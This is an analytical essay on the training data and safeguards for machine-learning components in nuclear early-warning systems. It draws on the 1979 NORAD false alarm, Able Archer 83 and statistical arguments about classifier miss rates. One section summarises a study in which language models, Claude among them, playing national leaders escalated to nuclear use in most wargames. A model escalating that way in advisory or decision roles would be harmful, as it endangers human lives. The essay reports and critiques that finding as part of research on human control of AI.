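Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, argue for synthetic data but also present much of the case against it. The paper concerns military command systems in general, which have to recognise the outbreak of war even though wars between states are very rare. No data exist on future wars, and Simpson and colleagues doubt that data from past wars would be useful for training, so they call synthetic data "the only realistic method" of training a system for such events.

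Simpson and colleagues then describe two ways this method could fail. A detailed simulation of a war is hard to validate, and a system trained on it may perform reliably only in a narrow set of scenarios. A more abstract simulation depends on what a country's armed forces believe about their enemy. If the enemy did something the simulation's designers had not imagined, the system would mistake it for something else. They also quote another researcher, Zhang, who warns that algorithms trained for strategic decisions may be "effectively useless" where simulations cannot be based on physics.

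The only available method may still be inadequate, so the two claims are compatible. The paper relies on theory and earlier literature rather than tests of a trained system, so it cannot show how often such simulations fail. But its distinction between physical and strategic simulation fits the evidence from missile defence, where engineers can check a flight model against a real flight but cannot test a model of an opponent's plans in a comparable way.

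Instead of predicting the enemy's plan, developers could use domain randomisation, which is meant to vary the scenarios so widely that a real attack would fall somewhere among them. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that this approach can work well for images, and that variety often helps more than realism. In those experiments, however, every label stays correct because changing the light or the background does not change whether an object is a vehicle. More varied raids would not settle the scenario writers' disagreement over whether five missiles mean a nuclear attack.

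Simpson and colleagues conclude that AI should take on functions that are complicated but not complex, meaning tasks that a simulation can represent adequately, unlike strategic decisions that depend on context and judgement. DoD accredits a simulation for one use at a time, so a reviewer could accept simulated launches for testing a detector, because real launches confirm them, but reject the same simulator's "nuclear attack" labels as evidence of how often a warning system would miss an attack.

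## Exercises and wargames as a source of data

Armed forces rehearse nuclear warning with real crews, real equipment and sometimes real missiles. These exercises produce records of what duty officers do when an attack appears on their screens, and of how an opponent's forces behave while they practise for war. A simulator can produce an attack by 300 missiles, but it cannot show either of these things. Wargames, in which players act as leaders in a fictional conflict, produce decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons.

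### What an exercise records

Organisers feed simulated sensor inputs into the warning system to give crews something to assess. The usefulness of these synthetic data to developers depends partly on where they enter the system. Simulated satellite measurements could help train a launch detector, but a finished message giving the number of missiles and their points of impact could not, because it contains no heat or radar signal.

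Exercises also involve real launches and movements of forces, such as the Soviet training launches near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), one missile's trajectory seemed to lead to an impact point in the United States. Developers can use such a record as an example of a launch that was not an attack. Data on the movements of aircraft, ships and headquarters supply some of the context that infrared and radar records lack.

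Finally, exercise logs show the decisions of operators: what a crew concluded, how long it took and whom it called.

| Record | Detecting a launch | Identifying the missile type | Estimating a raid's size and targets | Judging whether a nuclear attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensor inputs | Useful if they imitate sensor measurements | Useful for known signatures | Useful, even for raids of hundreds | Only the scriptwriter's idea of an attack |
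| Real movements of forces | Real examples, if missiles fly | Real examples of the types fired | Small salvos | Negative examples with some context |
| Decisions of operators | No sensor data | No sensor data | The crew's count, for comparison | The crew's verdict on a scripted attack |

A model trained on a crew's decisions would learn to imitate the crew, including its mistakes. The crew usually knows it is in an exercise, so its calm or its readiness to declare an attack may not carry over to a real alarm. An exception occurred on 9 November 1979, when American crews faced a simulated attack without knowing it was simulated.

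### The alarm of 9 November 1979

NORAD was then testing new warning computers, called the 427M system, at its command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The test software simulated a Soviet missile attack. That day the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command centres.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) reported the incident to President Jimmy Carter. In the main account, Defence Secretary Harold Brown says that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference.

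Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. They received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching.

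Brown writes that the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data were live for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment. The two accounts may refer to different steps.

By then some forces had already reacted. According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters had taken off, as had the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

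The public accounts disagree about the size of the apparent attack. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. In this second-hand account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Brown's memorandum does not mention the calls. A later National Security Archive posting gives a figure of 1,400 missiles on the screens.

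Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion, because the source was the test software and nobody established how its output reached the live display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure of the machine that generated the messages. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

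Officials also drew different conclusions about the system from the incident. Brown, who was responsible for the system, found the incident reassuring overall because people had overridden a computer's mistake under pressure. GAO, which had no such responsibility, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of this period.

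### Keeping realistic attack data away from live systems

Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data entered the system as real two more times.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, engineers were checking a new radar on the west coast that was not yet in service. Two simulations went well, but in the third a computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite system, someone at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The file contains two accounts of this error. In one, the operator in Australia was at fault, and in the other,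 the fault lay with an operator at Buckley in Colorado who had given the wrong order.

A general supervised each test, and no forces reacted to either error. The organisers of the second test had notified all participants 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept a telephone line open to every user, so everyone knew at once what had happened.

The lasting remedy was to separate software testing physically from the live warning system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm but was refused for lack of money. After the alarm, Hart and Goldwater report, officials completed approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months in under two months. A test centre with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain began work in September 1980. GAO put its cost at $16 million and expected it to prevent this type of false alert, because engineers no longer tested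 software on the live system.

A machine-learning project would create the same danger on a larger scale. Its developers would want thousands or millions of realistic attack records and a chance to try the classifier on the computers that will run it. The 1979 incident suggests keeping those records in a separate facility and moving only the finished model into the operational system. Even then, nobody should test the model by feeding simulated attacks into live equipment.

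Better data would also make a leak harder to recognise. In 1979, crews recognised that the attack on NORAD's display was false because the satellites and radars showed no attack. A model that combines satellite and radar data needs simulated attacks in which all the sensors agree. If a record of such an attack reached every display, crews would not see that discrepancy.

### Why exercise data mislead a learner

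Clearly marking simulated data, as the organisers did on 6 March 1980, helps people avoid mistakes, but a model trained on the data may learn to recognise the mark instead of the attack. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but will not do so in use.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers train a simple classifier on equal numbers of exercise attacks and harmless events. Many missiles rise at once in 98 per cent of the attacks and 2 per cent of the harmless events. An exercise code appears in 99.9 per cent of the attacks and, through filing errors, in 0.1 per cent of the harmless events. If the classifier treats the two features as independent, then for a real attack with many missiles and no code it calculates these odds:

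(0.98 / 0.02) × (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.049

This is a probability of about 5 per cent, so the classifier would dismiss the attack. The missing code lowers the probability more than the missiles raise it. On exercise data, where the code is present, the classifier would be almost perfect.

Developers can delete a code, but other regularities in exercises are harder to remove. Organisers need staff to be on duty and users to be informed, so they schedule exercises. The test of 6 March 1980 ran from 17:00 to 23:00 Greenwich time, and the order to throw the switch came at exactly 19:00. A model might learn that attacks begin on the hour. Scripts also fix the order of events, often with a steady build-up that gives each crew member something to do. Injected tracks may lack the gaps and noise of real sensor data.

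Repeated scenarios make a dataset look larger than it is. If m crews each play the same scenario and their records have a correlation of ρ, then n records are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Twenty crews that each play the same five scenarios produce 100 records. If records of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.9, the 100 records are equivalent to between five and six independent ones. Developers would have to keep all records of one scenario in the same training or test set, as they would with several recordings of one launch.

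Developers can look for shortcuts by training a second model only on incidental information, such as each record's start time, file format and length. If that model can distinguish attacks from harmless events, the main classifier could be using the same information. They can also take a feature suspected of marking attack records, add it to harmless ones, and see whether the main classifier's output changes. Both checks work only for regularities that someone has thought of.

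Even with every mark removed, developers would have to decide how to label an exercise. They could label it as the attack it portrays, in which case the label comes from the script, or as the harmless event it was. The second label is true, but almost every mass intercontinental raid in the archive is an exercise, a test or an error like the one in 1979. A classifier trained on true labels could therefore learn that hundreds of missiles crossing the Arctic are always a false alarm.

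### When an exercise looks like preparation for war

Exercises that move real forces create the reverse problem, because an opponent sees the movements without knowing the script. The KGB's computer model VRYAN was part of a wider Soviet effort to detect preparations for a Western first strike. The National Security Archive explains that RYAN was the KGB's code name for the feared attack, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices.

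In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. A staff that rehearses these procedures realistically sends many of the same messages as one that intends to release the weapons, so an observer can learn less from these messages as rehearsals become more realistic.

The Soviet Union responded with more intelligence flights and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. American observers could in turn have seen these measures as preparation for war. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, by Jones, Blanton and Harper, highlights an American air force general who helped stop the escalation. According to the official report they published, he acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

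The correct label for such movements therefore depends on how the other side responded. The records of November 1983 belong under "no attack", but they might not have if the general had raised the alert level of his own forces. A classifier trained on the Soviet movements alone would learn to classify them as harmless, when they may have been harmless only because he did not respond to them.

Experts still disagree about how alarmed Moscow was. A 1984 American intelligence estimate called the Soviet reaction elaborate but concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to top secret material, took the danger much more seriously. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes the board's conclusion that the United States "may have inadvertently placed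 our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

Historians are divided along similar lines. Some consider the Soviet warnings of war largely a show meant to influence Western opinion, and others see real fear of a war through miscalculation. In *The 1983 War Scare*, Jones (2013) presents many American and Russian sources and concludes that they suggest both. That is plausible, since a government can exaggerate a real fear, and Soviet leaders, soldiers and spies may not all have believed the same thing.

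The board's wording, "may have", is also cautious, and its report was an American interpretation of Soviet intentions. Specialists with access to secret files still disagree, decades later, about whether the Soviet government feared an attack, so annotators could hardly supply reliable labels for the intentions behind military movements. A classifier trained on their labels would learn one school's interpretation of those intentions.

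### What wargames add

Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so strategists have long used wargames to study how one might begin. Some games train the players, and others are meant to answer a question. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the result as data on human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. The players' reasons matter as much as their moves, so organisers question the players afterwards.

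A warning service could run such games to see how people would use a learned component. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players put off decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations. During a nuclear alarm, such a delay could use up much of the time available. A game can therefore help designers decide what to display, even if it cannot help them train the classifier.

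However, organisers run many games only once or twice because preparing them takes a lot of work. Language models can play far more often. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them, including Claude and GPT-5.2, play leaders of nuclear-armed states against one another in 21 games. At each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose an action, which let Payne compare its reasoning with its behaviour.

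According to Panda and Reddie's summary, at least one side made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for targets on or near a battlefield, were used in 95 per cent, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes occurred in 76 per cent. These percentages correspond to 20 and 16 games out of 21. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent. They were not fully independent, because the same three models played all of them.

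The models behaved differently from one another. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne's paper on the experiments, reports that GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended scenarios and tended to lose because its opponents escalated more readily. Claude, playing a declining great power, wrote in one passage that it could not risk looking weak and relied on its larger arsenal.

Payne thinks these results confirm the strategist Herman Kahn's idea of escalation dominance, which holds that the side that can credibly threaten to go one step further gains leverage over the other. But Panda and Reddie point out that Kahn's writings are among the texts language models train on. A model that acts as Kahn described may be reproducing his argument, so its behaviour is weak evidence that he was right about people.

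Panda and Reddie give two further reasons why the models might escalate so readily. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but untested. Payne suggests another cause, the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers.

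Panda and Reddie's main objection is to treating games between language models as wargames. They argue that these games produce data about language models, and Payne himself presents his work as a study of "machine psychology". Both critics work on wargames with human players, so they have a professional interest in separating the two, but the distinction is valid regardless. The experiments are relevant to anyone who wants a language model to advise leaders in a crisis, but they do not show how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons.

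A developer could do real damage by taking 20 nuclear uses in 21 games as the prior probability that a crisis turns nuclear. The classifier would then start from odds of 20 to 1 in favour of an attack, before receiving any sensor data. The data would have to be 20 times as likely under a harmless explanation as under an attack to bring the odds back to even.

Human games have a similar bias, because organisers usually choose scenarios in which leaders are already considering nuclear weapons. How often players use these weapons therefore depends partly on the choice of scenario.

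Panda and Reddie see uses for language models in preparing games, such as writing scenarios and checking them for inconsistencies, and in analysing players' discussions afterwards. A warning service could also use them to draft attack scenarios for a simulator. But if the models have learned more about escalation than restraint, their drafts could have the same bias, so developers would have to check how often each kind of crisis in the drafts ended in an attack.

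Wargames produce no sensor data, whether the players are people or language models. An order to launch 50 missiles appears only as a line in a transcript, with no plume, radar echo or flight path. To train a classifier with it, developers would have to run the order through a physics simulator, and the game would supply only the number of missiles, their targets and their timing. Twenty groups of players might choose more varied attacks than one scenario author would, and developers could use that variety to test how much the classifier's output depends on the form of the attack.

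## Limiting a classifier to what its data support

Neither simulators nor exercises can show how often the ministry's classifier would miss a real nuclear attack. The developers could therefore limit its role by using it only to detect launches, training it only on normal conditions, withdrawing it when its inputs differ markedly from its training data, or running it without letting its output influence anyone's decisions.

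### Leaving attack assessment to rules and people

In the first design, the learned component only reports launches or filters out fires and reflections. Software that follows written rules counts the tracks and calculates where they are heading, and the crew judges whether the country is under attack. McDonnell and colleagues consider highly structured tasks such as image recognition a perfect fit for AI, and other tasks too complex to put into a form AI can solve. Launch detection is highly structured, and developers have thousands of real launches to train and test on.

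The missing attack data then become a problem for the next stage. Let a be the chance that the detector fails to give the crew a usable picture of an attack, and b the chance that the rules and the crew misjudge the attack when they do have one:

miss rate = a + (1 − a) · b

Developers can estimate a from ordinary launches, but not for launches in the glare of nuclear explosions. Nobody can measure b. If b were 20 per cent, reducing a from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower the total miss rate only from 20.8 to 20.1 per cent.

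Moving the problem is still worthwhile. A rule that reports a mass raid at 50 or more missiles is as untested against real attacks as a trained classifier, but a reviewer can read it, dispute the number and have it changed. Rules often do poorly in novel situations, as Horowitz and colleagues point out. The crew can take context into account, as Petrov did in 1983, but one officer's correct judgement is weak evidence about the size of b.

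The detector's errors also affect the rules. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of launches, independently of one another, and 52 missiles are on their way. The rule needs at least 50 tracks, so it works only if the detector misses no more than two missiles, which has a probability of about 51 per cent. Measuring the miss rate before writing the rule lets engineers set the threshold low enough to allow for missed launches.

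A noise filter needs more care than a detector that only adds information, because it can remove the evidence of an attack before anyone sees it. At 10,000 infrared events a year, a crew receives about 27 a day, and a filter that removed nine in ten would leave about three. Sorting the events by priority and deleting none would be safer. A fixed rule could also bypass the filter, for instance by sending the crew every group of heat sources that appear together in known missile fields, regardless of the filter's output. Developers could use harmless data to count the extra events this rule would send.

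Even so, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* treats how narrow a task is and how critical it is as largely independent, so a component that only augments a person's abilities can still be safety-critical. Aviation engineers can often assign a lower assurance level to one item if an independent item backs it up, but EASA does not allow such reductions within a learned component. If the filter could cause a missed attack by hiding a launch, a conventional backup would not by itself bring it within EASA's present limits. The filter would be easier to accept if it only highlighted events and the crew also received the unfiltered display.

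The design depends on operators who can still assess events themselves. McDonnell and colleagues warn that operators who use an AI system for a long time may stop examining its results critically and notice only obvious failures. EASA asks applicants to assess this loss of skill and counter it with training. For a warning crew, that training would mean regularly assessing events with the filter off.

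### Learning what is normal

The second design needs no attack examples for training. As in the Purdue reactor, a model learns from ordinary records and scores each new record by how unusual it is. The system flags any record that scores above a threshold.

Developers can set this threshold from harmless data alone. They take n harmless records that they did not use for training, rank them by score, and put the threshold at the k-th highest. If the next harmless record comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands among the top k, and so causes a false flag, is:

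k / (n + 1)

If the threshold is set at the hundredth-highest score among 100,000 harmless events, about a decade's worth at the 2015 rate, a new harmless event has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged. The classifier would wrongly flag around ten events a year for the crew. This result does not depend on the type of model or on any assumption about attacks.

A threshold set using only harmless data gives no information about the miss rate. Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events. If the scores of real attacks had the same spread, the system would flag 99.8 per cent of attacks if their average score were 6, but only 14 per cent if it were 2, and the harmless data are equally compatible with either average.

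A flag also doesn't show that an attack is under way. At ten flags a year, a system that had run since 1970 would have produced more than 500, none of them for a nuclear attack. Some would have come from faulty sensors, others from new rockets or the first night of a war. A real attack could also go unflagged, since a single nuclear missile fired along a familiar test route might look normal for most of its flight.

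The false-flag rate holds only while normal conditions stay the same. If a crisis doubled the number of events and 5 per cent of them exceeded the threshold, the crew would get nearly three flags a day instead of one every five weeks. Developers could retrain the model on the new conditions, but it might then learn to treat an opponent's preparations for war as normal. EASA would not accept a model that retrained itself in service, so people would have to decide when to retrain it.

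McDonnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that monitors an opponent's nuclear forces for changes and gives too much weight to routine fluctuations. A second system uses its output to prepare warnings for leaders, and a leader decides to use nuclear weapons based on those warnings. In another of their examples, a leader asks whether an attack is "likely", and the system treats the word as meaning a probability above 50 per cent, while the leader understands something higher. An anomaly detector should therefore report what is unusual and by how much, without translating this into a probability of attack.

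EASA requires a labelled test set even for unsupervised learning, which limits how much labelling developers can avoid. It also initially restricts unsupervised learning to level D, which covers only functions whose failure has minor consequences, and expects the operational design domain (ODD) to be harder to define without labelled data. Developers may meet some of the objectives by training a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, but then they have to label the data.

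Developers could test an anomaly detector on real events by withholding a whole category from training. For example, they could train it on records up to the end of 2023 and see whether it flags the Iranian raids that began in April 2024. This would measure its detection rate for a kind of event absent from its training data. That rate may not hold for a nuclear attack, which could be more or less conspicuous than the raids. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful for finding sensor faults and choosing which records analysts should examine first.

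### Withdrawing the component when its inputs look unfamiliar

A classifier gives an answer even to an input unlike anything in its training data, and that answer can be wrong even when the classifier's confidence is high. EASA therefore wants applicants to write requirements for monitoring the ODD during operation and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A simple monitor checks whether each parameter listed in the ODD is within its range. A more elaborate one measures how far an input is from the training examples and rejects it if the distance is too great, in which case the system ignores the classifier's answer.

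For most components this is a sensible precaution. A landing system can hand control back to the pilot in unfamiliar weather, and the pilot can go around and try again. But a nuclear attack would itself be unfamiliar. Let r be the share of attacks that the monitor rejects, h the share of accepted attacks that the classifier recognises, and b the share of rejected attacks that the fallback recognises:

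attacks recognised = (1 − r) · h + r · b

The table assumes that the classifier recognises 95 per cent of the attacks that the monitor accepts. All the figures are invented.

| Attacks the monitor rejects | No fallback | Fallback recognises 50% | Fallback recognises 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 48% | 73% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 91% |

If the monitor rejects most attacks, the result depends almost entirely on the fallback. Tests would not reveal this, because the monitor might reject only one ordinary launch in 1,000 and appear to have no drawback. Developers could loosen the monitor to accept more attacks, but the classifier would then classify inputs that its data do not support, and the 95 per cent would be a guess. Tightening the monitor prevents those unsupported answers but leaves the crew with no answer from the classifier.

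In a raid of 300 missiles, each plume might look like thousands that the sensors have recorded, and only the number and timing would be new. A monitor that examined single launches would leave the launch detector running, while one that examined the whole raid would take an attack classifier out of use. This is another reason to limit the learned component to detecting launches, but it doesn't hold if nuclear explosions or sensor damage make single launches look unfamiliar too.

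A safe fallback would have to be running already when the monitor withdrew the classifier, because an intercontinental missile reaches its target in less than 30 minutes and a crew could not spend ten minutes starting another system. EASA's example of a traditional backup suits this purpose. EASA may also require the protective layer to be independent of the learned component. If the two used the same merged data stream, one fault could disable both.

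The crew would also need to understand what the withdrawal meant. If the display just stopped showing an alarm, the crew might take this as reassurance. The display should show that the classifier has no assessment and keep the original sensor data in view. EASA asks designers to tell users what failed, why, and how this affects the results, using colours or sounds to attract attention. Where applicable, designers should also tell users which other sources they can turn to and how long the problem is expected to last.

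The classifier's withdrawal should not count as an alarm either. An unfamiliar input might come from a new rocket, a failing sensor or an attack, and the monitor cannot distinguish between them. A rule that raised the alert level whenever the classifier withdrew would therefore increase the risk of war even when the cause was a new rocket or a failing sensor.

Finally, the fallback has to be good enough to rely on alone. For attack assessment, it would be the fixed rules and people of the first design, and nobody knows how often they would miss an attack either. If a ministry trusted them to take over at the hardest moment, it would have to explain what the classifier added the rest of the time. The classifier might save the crew work or give earlier notice of ordinary launches, and the developers could measure both.

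### Running the component without authority

Developers can also run the classifier in shadow operation, where it receives the same live data as the existing system but nobody on duty sees its output. Analysts compare the two systems' outputs afterwards. Because the classifier cannot affect a decision, the trial adds little danger as long as the classifier's computers cannot send anything to the live system.

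The trial produces fresh data that the developers could not have used for training or tuning. It can show whether the classifier keeps up with the data stream, how it reacts to a new satellite, and how often it raises false alarms. By the same calculation as for archived harmless events, a year with 10,000 events and no false alarms would put the false alarm rate below about one in 3,300 events with 95 per cent confidence. More years without false alarms would lower this limit, but the developers would probably retrain the model in the meantime and the Space Force would replace some of the satellites, so the count would have to start again.

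As long as no attack occurs, the trial gives no evidence about missed attacks, because its record is equally likely whether the classifier would recognise every attack or none. A program that always output "no attack" would get a perfect score, better than that of a useful classifier that raised one false alarm.

Shadow operation is much more informative for launch detection, because real launches occur. Analysts can even estimate how many launches both systems missed. Suppose the existing system detects 190 launches in a year, the new one detects 180, and 171 are on both lists. The new system has detected 171 of the existing system's 190 launches, or 90 per cent. If the two systems' misses are independent, the new system's 180 detections are also 90 per cent of all launches, so there were 200 in total. The two lists together contain 199, so both systems missed one. However, both depend on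 the same satellites and are affected by the same clouds, so they probably miss the same launches more often than this estimate assumes, and the true number missed by both would be higher.

Testers cannot learn from a silent trial how crews would respond to the classifier. SIPRI warns that operators who distrust a system may disregard correct data, while those who rely on it too much may escalate without checking further. Testers would have to study these responses with crews in a training centre. If they showed the output to the crew on duty, it could influence the crew's verdicts, which would then no longer be an independent standard for judging the classifier.

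A long record without false alarms could also create pressure to give the classifier authority. EASA lists relevant in-service experience among the factors that determine how much extra protection a component needs. Ten years of peacetime operation would provide relevant experience of an attack classifier's false alarms, but not of its ability to detect an attack.

### The dispute over AI in early warning

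Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in 2019 that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce the risk of accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They pointed to its safety record in airliners and nuclear power plants, but considered machine learning too immature to operate independently of human control in nuclear operations. The safety record comes largely from rule-based systems in predictable settings, so it supports automating the processing of sensor data better than it supports using a machine-learning model to judge whether an attack is under way.

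Balakrishnan and colleagues expect future AI systems to give governments more time to prevent a crisis or prepare for one. They cite Rhombus Power, a company whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The Taliban attacked often enough to leave a record to learn from, but one correct forecast of an invasion is weak evidence of accuracy unless the number of false forecasts is also known. Balakrishnan and colleagues found no system that could reliably predict such events, and they recommend that analysts treat each model's output as one data point to compare with others rather than as finished intelligence.

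Faster processing may also fail to buy leaders time. McDonnell and colleagues think Russia will probably want AI to collect and merge warning data faster so that its leaders have longer to decide. They add that if each country uses AI to act faster, its opponents have less time to respond, and all of them may decide in greater haste. The move from bombers to intercontinental missiles had a similar effect, cutting the time for an American decision from several hours to roughly 20 minutes. Faster processing gives leaders more time only if their opponents do not use the same technology to shorten the attack.

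SIPRI argues that the shortage of real examples of nuclear crises makes errors more likely when advanced AI supports decisions. It cites Hruby and Miller's work on nuclear weapon systems for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which predicts that states will probably keep using rule-based AI because of the consequences of failure. A government that fears losing its forces to a surprise attack may decide differently, and Horowitz and colleagues expect such governments to find automation most attractive. SIPRI also reports that researchers at Russia's defence ministry see the opacity and fragility of current models as a major constraint on their use in the country's missile forces, and that Chinese experts have described a lack of trustworthy AI as an obstacle for their own armed forces.

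The best reply to the sceptics is that AI has changed since most of their arguments appeared. Foundation models learn from large general collections of data, so they need far fewer examples to specialise in a new task. Such a model has probably been trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, and could describe a plausible attack without any sensor record of one. The claim that a model cannot recognise what it was never shown is therefore too strong. But foundation models help only with training, and the ministry would still have no real attacks to test the model on.

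The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. McDonnell and colleagues list the possible benefits at length, but say that achieving them will often require first solving problems such as poor training data. Few on either side would object to a learned launch detector with a measured error rate. They disagree over whether decision-makers should receive a learned assessment with a warning about its limits, or not receive it at all because they might give it too much weight. An unmeasured miss rate is a strong reason to withhold the assessment, especially since the absence of an alarm could falsely reassure a crew.

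### What governments have promised

Official commitments on AI and nuclear weapons concern human control rather than data. In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under an American defence law passed the following month, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on the use of nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

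The 2022 wording is the broadest, because "informing" a decision plausibly includes attack warning. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, and would allow a machine to supply the assessment behind it. Russia joined neither. All three texts predate the American administration that took office in January 2025. The law remains in force unless Congress changes it, but the other two are political statements that a later government could reinterpret or drop.

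None of the three sets a standard for the evidence behind a warning. Requiring a crew member to confirm every alert would probably satisfy the wording of each, even if nobody knew how often the system would miss an attack.
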